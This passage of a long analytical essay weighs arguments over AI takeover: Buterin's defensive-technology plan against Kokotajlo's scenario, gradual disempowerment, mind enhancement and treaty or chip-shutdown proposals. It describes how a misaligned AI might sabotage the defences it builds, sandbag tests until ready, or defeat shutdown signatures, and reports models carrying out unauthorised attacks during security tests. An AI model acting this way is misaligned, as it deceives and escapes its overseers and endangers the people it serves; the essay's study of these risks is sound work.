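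Kokotajlo sees no contradiction. He expects the leading companies to absorb their rivals or drive them out of business. The world would then still get many amazing technologies, but almost all of them would come from AIs working together towards misaligned goals. So the two men can disagree about whether anyone trustworthy will have the technology even if they agree about how fast it advances.

### Biological weapons

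Buterin's first defence against a pandemic is cleaner air, from filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps. He also proposes sensors that let people find out within hours that they are infected, and treatments that strengthen the immune system against many diseases at once.

R0 is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks if defences push the number of new infections per case below 1. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin roughly guesses that better air would divide transmission by 4, immediate warnings by 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together they would divide it by 18, within his overall estimate of 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles, for which the usual estimate of R0 is 12 to 18.

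| R0 without defences | New infections per case with all three defences | If nobody detects the infection | With better air only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 2 | 3 |
| 18 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 |

At the top of the range, the defences barely keep measles cases from growing. They also depend heavily on detection, which an attacker would design its weapon to escape. To address this, Buterin proposes equipment that can recognise new viral sequences in the environment, unlike ordinary PCR tests, which look for known sequences. He expects the equipment to catch even an attack that combined several agents, each harmless alone.

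The estimates also assume wide adoption. If only half of all transmission happened in places with better air, total transmission would fall by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. Buterin admits that governments and businesses are slow today, but he argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings. In such a world, he would even expect a wearable device that makes and injects treatments for new infections and poisons as they appear.

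He concedes that these measures don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules). He thinks neither would allow the sudden, clean victory in the scenario, though a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. By his standard, defenses can be good enough without securing victory for humanity, because an AI that already has a powerful position might not attack if the attack would probably at least partly fail.

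For the biological defences to save more than a few hobbyists, Buterin says, three other things must be true:

- Local authorities, not all of them puppets of Consensus-1, run the world's physical security.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack all their defences at once.
- It does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

If each condition had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all three would hold about 51 per cent of the time. The AI would then have a 49 per cent chance of success, even if the biological defences were otherwise perfect. That is just below the 51 per cent threshold in the example based on Saklakov's model, so this AI would hold back.

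That result holds only if a failed attack would end the AI's chances of taking over, which Kokotajlo doubts. He accepts that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, which he and his colleagues kept simple for brevity, and that Buterin's measures could prevent a single decisive strike. But he argues that even if France's power grid resisted superintelligent hacking, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones from American and Chinese factories. Lukas Finnveden replied that governments might buy AI for their armed forces from several companies, so that no single AI commanded all the robots. Kokotajlo expected the United States to refuse, because using several suppliers would slow it down in the race with China and it would already trust OpenBrain's AIs.

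### Hacking and persuasion

Buterin thinks computer security will eventually favour defence strongly, though many security experts believe attackers will always find a way in. An attacker who alone had a superintelligent bug-finder would find many flaws, but if everyone had such tools, developers would find the flaws before releasing their programs. He cites a fall in bugs per thousand lines of well-made code, though his figures come from a survey that an AI tool compiled. He also points to better ways of isolating programs, so that a flaw in one does not expose the rest.

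He expects some bugs to remain because people's intentions are hard to specify and nobody will bother to perfect unimportant software. He says neither reason applies to the systems that keep people alive. If a hundred million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed could not make those systems secure, he would doubt that superintelligence was as powerful as the scenario assumes.

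Finding flaws one at a time may not be enough against a stronger opponent. If a vital program has 1,000 flaws and its developer has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of finding each, the chance of finding them all is only about 37 per cent. An attacker with the same tools might also miss any remaining flaw, but a better AI might not. Formal verification avoids this problem by proving that whole classes of flaw are absent, provided the specification is right and the hardware is sound. Buterin therefore wants manufacturers to design critical chips so that others can check them.

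Consensus-1 might instead persuade people that they need no defences and that anyone who builds some is a criminal. Buterin wants to counter this with a less uniform flow of information and with AI that runs on people's own devices and is loyal to them. Taiwan's Message Checker app, which scans messages on the user's phone for dangerous links and rumours, is a simple early example. An individual facing a super-persuader would then have the help of "a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer". Buterin admits that universal adoption would be very difficult to achieve within a few years, but thinks that protecting politicians, officials and some company staff might be enough.

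Kokotajlo asks where this analyser would come from. In his scenario, only DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, has an AI nearly as strong as OpenBrain's. DeepCent raced just as hard, so its AI is misaligned too, and American leaders would rightly refuse to trust it.

### Sheep, wolves and murderers

Buterin's general rule is to "armor the sheep" more and hunt the wolves less. He argues in *My response to AI 2027* that hunting every wolf requires universal surveillance by a hegemon. Without a hegemon, countries that try to watch and disarm one another make their neighbours less secure. He also argues that a powerful AI could take over a central defence system and use it to attack, whereas a filter in a school or a proof about a program is much harder to turn against its owner.

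Kokotajlo also prefers armour where there is a choice, but he points out that societies deal with murder by hunting down murderers, because giving everyone body armour would not be feasible. He would decide case by case, and he thinks armour is not enough against superintelligence. Weaker AIs might be misaligned without disaster, but the most powerful ones at any given time must be aligned.

The comparison with murder supports only part of this. Police can hunt murderers because they are stronger and society survives while they investigate. Neither would be true of a misaligned superintelligence that was already ahead of everyone. Kokotajlo therefore proposes preventing such a system from taking the lead, but this fails if the people responsible wrongly believe that the leading AI is aligned, as OpenBrain does. Buterin worries about this mistake because a strategy of building one dominant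 AI that is meant to be aligned could remove the countermeasures people would need if it turned out to be misaligned.

Despite this dispute, Kokotajlo shares Buterin's worry about relying on a single AI hegemon, and agrees that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if safety depends on others keeping up. Buterin still supports alignment research and a slower approach to superintelligence.

### Who would build the defences?

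Abram Demski raised a more basic objection in a comment on Kokotajlo's post. In the scenario, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, and people would rely on them to develop the defensive technology. The AIs could fail to invent a defence that would prevent a takeover, or could supply a poor version of it. Demski also thought a superintelligence would probably find a better method of attack than any humans can now describe, so separate defences against bioweapons, hacking and persuasion might not cover the method it chose.

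Another commenter, Viliam, imagined how this could work. The AI might produce filters that stopped every virus except its own. It could also make preparing for disaster look foolish, keep a list of the few people who prepared anyway, and kill them by other means.

Tom Davidson thought people could catch some sabotage of this kind. OpenBrain's staff could ask an AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI should have found, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it to stop.

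Kokotajlo replied by comparing the AI to OpenAI. Outside experts could list the ten best ways for the company to avoid concentrating power, OpenAI might be doing none of them, and people would still disagree about whether this showed bad intentions. An AI could likewise fund many impressive defensive projects and leave out the ones that would stop it. Finnveden answered that OpenBrain's staff would have more influence over their AIs than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted the defences. He had been imagining a company where the leaders trusted the AI and only a few junior employees were worried.

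Davidson's test also works only for ideas that human experts can have. That may be enough for lamps, filters and masks, which people understand and can test without a superintelligence. The test is much less useful for the wearable device, whose design might be too complicated for anyone but an AI to check. A society that wants defences it can trust would therefore do best to build the simple ones early.

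An aligned competitor, if one existed, could build the rest. Kokotajlo agrees that with careful preparation it could foil any particular attack, including one with bioweapons. But he thinks a six-month lag behind the stronger AI would probably be fatal, because that AI could find a strategy the defenders had not considered or sabotage their work. Davidson was less worried because physical construction takes years.

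A defender's late start matters less when construction takes longer. If attacker and defender work at the same speed and each need four years to build, a defender that starts six months late has finished seven-eighths of its work when the attacker is ready. If each needs only six months, that defender has finished nothing. Davidson's argument is therefore strongest for factories, armies and building ventilation, and weakest for software, which an attacker can copy in seconds.

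### Why the defences do not exist already

Eliezer Yudkowsky had not read Buterin's essay when he joined the discussion, but he challenged people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI in general. Some users had developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, and he asked where the AI was that could talk them out of it and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even after COVID-19, governments had not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in defences against the next threat.

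The question is awkward for d/acc because many of its technologies don't require superintelligence. Air filters and ultraviolet lamps, for example, already exist. Nielsen's point about public goods explains much of the delay in deploying them, but it also implies that the delay will continue unless governments or donors pay.

Nielsen's notes give more hopeful examples. People responded to acid rain, the hole in the ozone layer and other dangers with new technology and new rules, and they tended to respond more strongly to worse threats. But those dangers grew over years, which left people time to react. A takeover might give no such warning, so people would have to foresee it and prepare defences in advance, and Yudkowsky's examples are cases where foresight failed.

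Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*, describing the defences people start building now, the point where events diverge from the original, and how the misaligned AIs fail to take over by 2035. He predicted that Buterin would have trouble with the dates, because nobody could build the analysers until 2028, when OpenBrain's AIs might already be undermining anyone who tried. He agreed that there is more room for defensive technology if superintelligence arrives later.

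### Computer security in 2026

Events have tested Buterin's optimism most directly in computer security. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for the AI to find, and it had stronger security controls, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

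| OpenAI model | Successful attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, with help from a security firm. Its chief executive said he and his colleagues had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer", Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. No model had completed an attack on the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

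The test made the attackers' work easier. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Some targets are also still too hard for these models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges in tests on real software and hardware, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

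These results bear on the argument about a six-month lead. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks that leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model six months ahead can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long. On Zero Energy, one model never succeeded and the next always did. A defender slightly behind could therefore be safe from most attacks and still lose completely to one that passed a threshold.

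Followers have been catching up, at least among public models. AISI found this year that two recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The smaller gap helps both attackers and defenders who cannot afford the best models.

Defenders have used AI too, and many flaws have come to light. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Linux kernel developers, who maintain the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever", as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.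 Developers are using the same kind of tools as their attackers, which is an early form of what Buterin predicted.

But a flaw remains dangerous until somebody has written a fix and every user has installed it. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine, and can study a published fix to learn what the flaw was. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A company must make sure that an automatic repair does not break its systems, but a criminal does not have to worry about breaking them. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

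At the start of November, experts had not yet seen attacks rise to match the surge in flaws, but three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that the agency did not think AI had made established good practice obsolete. The agency thought AI had instead left less margin for error to organisations that neglect the basics. If that is right, ordinary precautions would still stop most current attacks that use AI.

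### From human attackers to a hostile AI

The evidence from real attacks supports Buterin's advice more than his forecast. Defences work against criminals who use AI, but many organisations have none. Over the summer, several models from leading companies reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing passwords or exposed keys. Perfect code would not have prevented that, so the defence-favouring future he expects depends on better security habits as well as fewer bugs.

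Zero Energy does not refute his forecast either. The network followed many of today's best practices, but its software and chips were not mathematically proven secure, and no AI was defending it. The result is evidence that the current security of well-run companies is inadequate. It does not show how long switching to something better would take, or whether a dangerous AI would arrive first.

Human attackers are a poor guide to how a misaligned superintelligence would behave. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals but will probably increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Most criminals want money and move on when a target is too difficult, so a company can protect itself partly by being harder to rob than its neighbours. This would not help against a superintelligence that needed to disable every defence in the world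 and could wait years for an opportunity.

A superintelligence might also hide what it could do. Security agencies learn from the attacks they detect, and AISI learns from models that try to succeed in its tests. This evidence can't show how well defences would hold against a system that deliberately performed badly until it was ready, or against attacks that no human or present AI has thought of, which were Demski's concern.

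The institute's work on misbehaving models comes closer to the danger he described. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or other components that the victim relies on, so an AI that supplied people's defences would be well placed to make one. The institute also disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission during a routine security test. Its staff identified the incident and could investigate it afterwards. They might not have managed this with a superintelligence.

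## If no AI wins: gradual loss of human control and the proposal to merge with AI

Good defences and a stable balance among many AIs might stop any one system from seizing power, but people could still lose control of the world by giving it away a little at a time. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described this danger in a 2025 paper, "Gradual Disempowerment". It differs from a takeover because no AI has to seize anything or even disobey its owner.

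### How people become unnecessary

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments now serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people, and that AI will remove this dependence.

Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want, so much of the economy produces food, housing and entertainment. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep their human staff lose business to those that replace them. Companies that keep human managers also lose business once AI makes better decisions. Wages then shrink as a share of income, and companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

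Culture depends on people too, because they write and pass on its songs, news and political arguments, so an idea that ruins everyone who believes it has trouble spreading. If AIs produced and exchanged most of this material, harmful ideas could spread more easily, and some of it might exploit human weaknesses.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and citizens have used this need to win a say in how their countries are run. A government funded by taxes on automated companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Some oil-rich states are a partial precedent, since they raise little tax from their citizens and allow them little influence.

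Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. People without wages have less money for political campaigns, and a government that does not need them has little reason to protect their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be global and permanent, and could even end in extinction. People need a lot of resources to live well, and an automated economy might use those resources for something else. They also think that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

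### The production web

Andrew Critch told a more detailed story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" describes a world with several powerful actors and no single winner.

The story begins with software that helps managers run their companies. It can also manage the staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction, property and utilities, until together they can operate without anyone else. Critch calls this network the production web. Within a few years, most of its companies have replaced all their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

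Goods become so cheap and plentiful that nobody can easily prove in court that the companies are doing harm. The companies stop using banks because human-run banks are too slow, so regulators can no longer trace their payments. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people rely on them for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

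Critch then changes the details, but every version ends the same way. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules. Those countries boom, and stricter ones must relax their rules or lose importance.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's AI would not stop the production web. He thinks people probably need to both reduce the competitive pressure and give each AI strong preferences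 against pushing humans aside.

### Evolution without a singleton

Bostrom (2004) had already drawn a more drastic conclusion from the same pressure in *The Future of Human Evolution*, which imagines a society of uploads, human minds that run on computers. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, so the population might double in days. Starting from a single upload, a population that doubled every week would outnumber everyone now alive in 33 weeks, if there were enough computers. Average income would fall towards the minimum needed to keep a copy running.

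To stay competitive, uploads would outsource their arithmetic, then their language skills, and eventually even decisions about their own lives to specialised software modules. Those who preferred to think for themselves would be less efficient and would gradually lose out. The society could become extremely rich and complex without containing anyone conscious. In a milder version, the workers remain conscious but do only drudgery, because friendship, humour and art no longer help anyone compete.

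Bostrom distinguishes losing one's resources from owning a shrinking share of the total. Suppose that companies run by people own 99 per cent of the economy and grow by 3 per cent a year, while fully automated companies own the other 1 per cent.

| Annual growth of automated companies | Time until they own half the economy | Size of human-run companies by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 70 years | 7.9 times their original size |
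| 50% | About 12 years | 1.4 times their original size |

In both cases people are richer than when they started. They might be content with that if their property were safe, but Bostrom doubts they could protect it indefinitely from much stronger competitors. Even if they could, he would regard the lost opportunities as a disaster.

His remedy is to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing outsourced thinking and subsidising minds that lead worthwhile lives. He argues that one country could not sustain such policies alone, because countries without them would outgrow it, and that only a singleton could control evolution. He does not claim that the bad outcome is the likely one, and he treats what to promote now as a separate question.

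This objection applies even if pluralism works as intended. Pluralists count on rivals to stop any AI, company or government from becoming too strong, but whoever keeps slower humans in charge falls behind those rivals. Polytheistic AI could therefore prevent a takeover and still lead to a world that people no longer run.

Pluralists have two partial answers. First, falling behind can take a long time. If a protective tax reduced a country's annual growth from 10 to 8 per cent, its economy would take about 38 years to fall to half the size of a neighbour's that started equal and kept growing at 10 per cent. Good defences could keep the country independent for longer. Second, a singleton could end the competition, but it would not make people useful again. A world authority with robot soldiers and AI workers would not need its subjects, who would have to rely on its goodwill.

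### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the gradual scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He objects that people in them see their own decline but organise little resistance. Both scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down.

People would probably resist, as they have in the past. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike to demand rules on AI. Jedlička expects more such conflict, perhaps between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the technology, and people who have lost work or independence because of it. Some people may become attached to AI companions while others rebel against machines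 that tell them what to do. He also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy.

He thinks the upheaval could even come before the technology. If enough people expect superintelligence, their reaction might redirect or stop its development. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", in contrast to the technological singularity, the point at which AI progress is supposed to transform everything.

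Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a less smooth transition, but weaker reasons to expect a better outcome. The machine-breakers had little lasting success. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI would remove that need. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that people could still lose control permanently. Differences between countries would not help much either if the least protective countries grew fastest, as in Critch's third version.

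Other critics think the danger is real but comparatively small. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that such risks are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. It suggests people might be able to deal with the problems as they appear. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might govern better and even give people more effective control.

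A related objection is that if a company's AI really acts for its shareholders, the profits still belong to people, who could live on dividends or on taxes on automated companies. They could also ask honest AI advisers whether anything was going wrong, and vote for changes.

Kulveit replied to arguments like these in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), which he presents as his own view and not his co-authors'. He compares them to a shell game, in which the pea is always under a different cup, because each answer relies on another institution under the same pressure. For example, someone who worries about lost wages hears that the state will share out the profits. If they ask why a state that no longer needs its citizens would do so, they hear that voters will insist.

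This is a fair warning, but it does not prove that all the institutions would fail together. A country that gave every citizen a secure share of its AI companies while citizens still had bargaining power would be in a much better position. Few countries are close to doing this, and share ownership is so unequal worldwide that most people would have very little to live on.

### Humans as pets

Buterin largely accepts the worry, writing in *My techno-optimism* that even a stable world of many superintelligences would leave humans as pets. When he asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in, the most common answer was the Culture, from a series of novels by Iain Banks. People in the Culture live comfortably for about 400 years alongside AIs called Minds. Buterin noticed that the Minds are in charge and that people who do anything important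 are usually working for them.

In *Star Trek*, by contrast, human crews give orders to their ships' computers. Buterin thinks this arrangement would last perhaps a decade before the computers flew the ships alone, without corridors or artificial gravity. Like Critch and Bostrom, he blames competition, since civilisations in which humans played a smaller role would outperform those that insisted on human control.

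Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours in 2024, did not find the prospect so horrible. He had enjoyed his childhood without understanding what the adults around him were doing, and thought he could enjoy living that way again. Buterin replied that many people would rather live harshly as lions than peacefully as sheep, and gave the example of people with more than ten million dollars who keep working. Wiblin suspected that such people are just more visible than those who prefer a quiet life with their families.

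Opinion polls could settle which preference is more common, but not whether a comfortable life would last. Pets live well as long as their owners are kind and can afford to keep them. If the owners also have to compete, as in the production web, either condition might fail.

### From drawing tools to uploaded minds

Buterin proposes that people become superintelligent themselves. He told Wiblin that superintelligence will run the world in any case, so people who want to keep some say should try to make that superintelligence human.

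The first stage is software that works with people instead of replacing them. When Buterin used AI to make pictures, he found that one instruction was often enough to produce something dazzling, but getting a particular image he had in mind could take 20 rounds of corrections. He wants more tools designed for this kind of repeated correction. He also mentions the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal to divide an AI into separate parts for planning, acting and interpreting information, with human feedback between them. If people take part in each decision, they have less reason to leave the high-level planning to the AI, which might get it badly wrong.

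Later tools could track a user's eyes and scan some brain activity, which would lead to brain-computer interfaces, devices that let a brain and a computer exchange signals directly. Buterin expects these to shorten each exchange from seconds to milliseconds and make it much easier to ask a computer for help. Biologists might also find ways to improve the brain itself. The final stage is uploading minds to computers, which would make people easier to protect because they could keep backup copies of themselves. He admits he could be wrong about the route and suggests exploring about ten routes at once.

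Buterin's plan has a political advantage too, because it offers developers something profitable to build, while the AI safety movement mostly tells them to stop. He also thinks a large interface industry would have a commercial reason to argue against AI that is entirely separate from people.

### Can enhancement arrive first?

Wiblin's first objection was that dangerous AI might exist within five or ten years, long before people could merge with it.

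Brain-computer interfaces have improved, but mainly as medical devices. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that an implant had let a woman produce 62 words a minute by trying to talk, though she could no longer speak clearly. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, so a healthy person would have communicated faster by speaking. The company Neuralink gave its first human volunteer an implant in January 2024, and he used it to move a computer cursor. By September 2025, 12 people had Neuralink implants. Buterin's plan needs implants that make healthy people think better, which is a different task from restoring lost speech or movement.

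Uploading is much further away. In 2024, scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many, and uploading would also require turning the wiring diagram into a working mind.

AI is improving faster than brain implants are. Companies release stronger models every few months, while a new implant needs years of trials on human volunteers. AI could speed up the neuroscience, but the AI that could help most would probably be the kind that people hoped to match by merging with AI.

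Buterin replies that nobody knows how much time is left. He told 80,000 Hours that he gives some probability to superintelligence arriving in five years, some to fifty and some to five hundred, so enhancement research is worth doing even if it pays off only in the longer cases. The research also gives people who want to delay AI an answer when others ask what the delay is for. This is a good reason to fund it now, but it implies that enhancement will come too late if superintelligence arrives soon, unless somebody slows AI down. Yudkowsky and Soares, who also want people to enhance their minds, would halt AI development first.

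### Who would be enhanced first?

Even if enhancement came in time, the first people to have it might use it to dominate everyone else. Buterin acknowledges this fear, and also that some changes might be irreversible. He points out that an interface could both read and write to people's minds, and he asked Wiblin whether people would want Microsoft, Google or Huawei to upload their minds.

He therefore wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead the work, so that outsiders can inspect the designs and build their own. He argues that independent superintelligent AIs would make all these problems worse. He adds that a divide between enhanced and unenhanced people already exists, because some people can use ChatGPT and others cannot.

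The last comparison is weak. Someone who starts using a chatbot a year late can catch up quickly, and an early user cannot use the extra year to become permanently cleverer than everyone else. An enhanced person might, by using a better mind to design further improvements. The growth that makes polytheistic AI unstable could therefore make a society of enhanced people unstable too. Uploads would add the problem of copying, since one rich person could pay for a million copies while others could afford one or none.

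Open designs would reduce the danger of hidden controls and make a monopoly harder to keep, but someone would still have to pay for the surgery and computers. Enhancement would spread power only if it reached many people at about the same time, and Buterin has not explained who would pay for that.

### The bird inside the aeroplane

Wiblin also expected a human brain to slow down a superintelligence, an objection that would apply even if everyone could merge with AI on the same day. He asked Buterin to imagine designing the fastest way to fly from New York to London, and argued that nobody would build the machine around a living bird, because the bird would only slow it down.

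The burden could be large. Suppose a decision takes ten seconds of human thought, five seconds of typing and reading, and one second of computing. A perfect brain-computer interface would remove the typing and reading, cutting the total from 16 seconds to 11. An AI that did the human's thinking a thousand times faster, the speed advantage Buterin expects of a superintelligence, would cut it to about one second.

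Buterin answered that intelligence is unlike flight. Engineers can specify flight as a mathematical problem and solve it with almost no knowledge of society. Success in the world often depends on politics, deception and detecting deception, and Robin Hanson has argued that human intelligence evolved largely for these purposes. Buterin added that developers already build the aeroplane around a bird, since they train AI on enormous amounts of human-made text and video.

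This reply shows that human knowledge is valuable, but not that a living person has to remain part of the system. An AI that has learned from the text and video may already have most of what the person could contribute. People would keep one clear advantage in knowing what they themselves want, which is why Buterin's pictures took 20 rounds of corrections. That advantage matters less in a contest for money or territory, where an AI can win without pleasing any particular person.

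Uploading might remove the difference in speed, because an upload could run on faster computers. Buterin accepts that competition could then cause another problem, described in Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Uploads who wanted to reproduce would multiply until nobody could afford leisure, and the survivors might be less and less conscious. Bostrom feared something similar in 2004. Buterin calls this outcome a real fear and says his first instinct in such a world might be to leave in a spacecraft at 99 per cent of the speed of light.

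Wiblin thought that merging could work only if people banned AI without a human component, which he called "a heavy lift". Buterin disputed the comparison with the bird but did not say how such a ban would work. The ban would need the same worldwide enforcement as a ban on superintelligence.

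## Restraint by agreement without a world ruler

People who favour restraint by agreement deny premise 4, that only an authority without rivals could enforce a worldwide ban on dangerous AI. They think rival states could enforce a ban together while staying independent. Several groups have designed such arrangements in detail, so readers can check how much power each design would create and who would hold it.

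Buterin came to the idea gradually. In his January 2025 follow-up essay, *d/acc*, he admits that his 2023 essay had only vaguely urged people not to build risky forms of superintelligence. The criticism he found most compelling was that defensive technology might need half a century, while AGI could be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. He therefore asked what regulation he would support if the risk were high and only about five years remained.

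### A pause button for AI hardware

His first choice is legal liability, which lets people sue those whose AI harms them. He would place it mainly on users, because they decide what an AI does and, if liable, would prefer systems that stay under their control. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold liable the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. He even suggests suing the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause great harm, which would give everyone a reason to secure their computers.

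Liability could discourage the smaller accidents that might precede a takeover, but no court could award damages after the takeover itself. Liability also does little to restrain armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligence.

If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of work in an emergency could be worth a hundred years of work in complacent times. One version would operate as follows:

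1. Manufacturers fit a secure chip to new industrial AI hardware, but not to consumer devices.
2. Each week, three major international bodies publish digital signatures. At least one of the bodies has no military ties.
3. The hardware goes online to look for the signatures and stops working unless it finds all three.

The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could keep one running without keeping them all running. Buterin wants this all-or-nothing design because governments that order a shutdown by law tend to exempt their own armed forces. Under his scheme, a government could keep its military AI running only if it let its enemies' AI run too. He prefers limiting everyone equally to a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits.

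The scheme is much better at preventing a hostile AI from staying on than at preventing a needless shutdown. If an AI had an independent 10 per cent chance of deceiving each body, it would have a 0.1 per cent chance of obtaining all three signatures. But if each body had a 2 per cent chance per year of wrongly refusing to sign, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about 6 per cent per year. A body could also threaten to refuse unless it got something else it wanted. Bostrom's proposal for cryptographic keys avoids this problem by requiring two-thirds of the countries to act together before anything stops.

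The design exempts no one, not even hospitals, so the three bodies might hesitate until it was too late. Older hardware would also lack the lock, as would any chips that a country secretly made without it. Buterin suggests random inspections, which would first require an agreement among the countries that make chips.

His 2026 proposal for a "transparent sandbox" applies a similar idea to a single powerful model. It would split the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour) across several jurisdictions, so a government that seized the data centres on its territory would have only part of the model. This offers an answer to the question of who controls the finished AI, which Plan C leaves open. But a sandbox cannot stop somebody from training a second model outside it, so it would have to be combined with limits on hardware. It also protects people from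 one another better than it protects them from the AI, which could still try to persuade people in every jurisdiction.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a complete treaty, article by article. They work for MIRI, and the treaty sets out in detail the halt that MIRI now seeks.

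The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. Its members would limit the computing used to train an AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers could freely do training runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, but would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and could do none above that. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, so nobody could legally train another like it, although people could keep using existing models.

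Inspectors can enforce these limits because the strongest AIs need thousands of specialised, expensive chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they perform roughly 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, so they would take two years to reach the upper limit and a week to reach the lower one.

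The draft also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make cheating easier to hide. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. Officials would interview people who used to work in banned fields and monitor where they went next. Anyone who exposed a secret project could claim asylum abroad.

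Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions", such as hacking a project, seizing its chips or bombing its data centres. The other members would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression if it was proportionate. Countries outside the treaty could also be targets.

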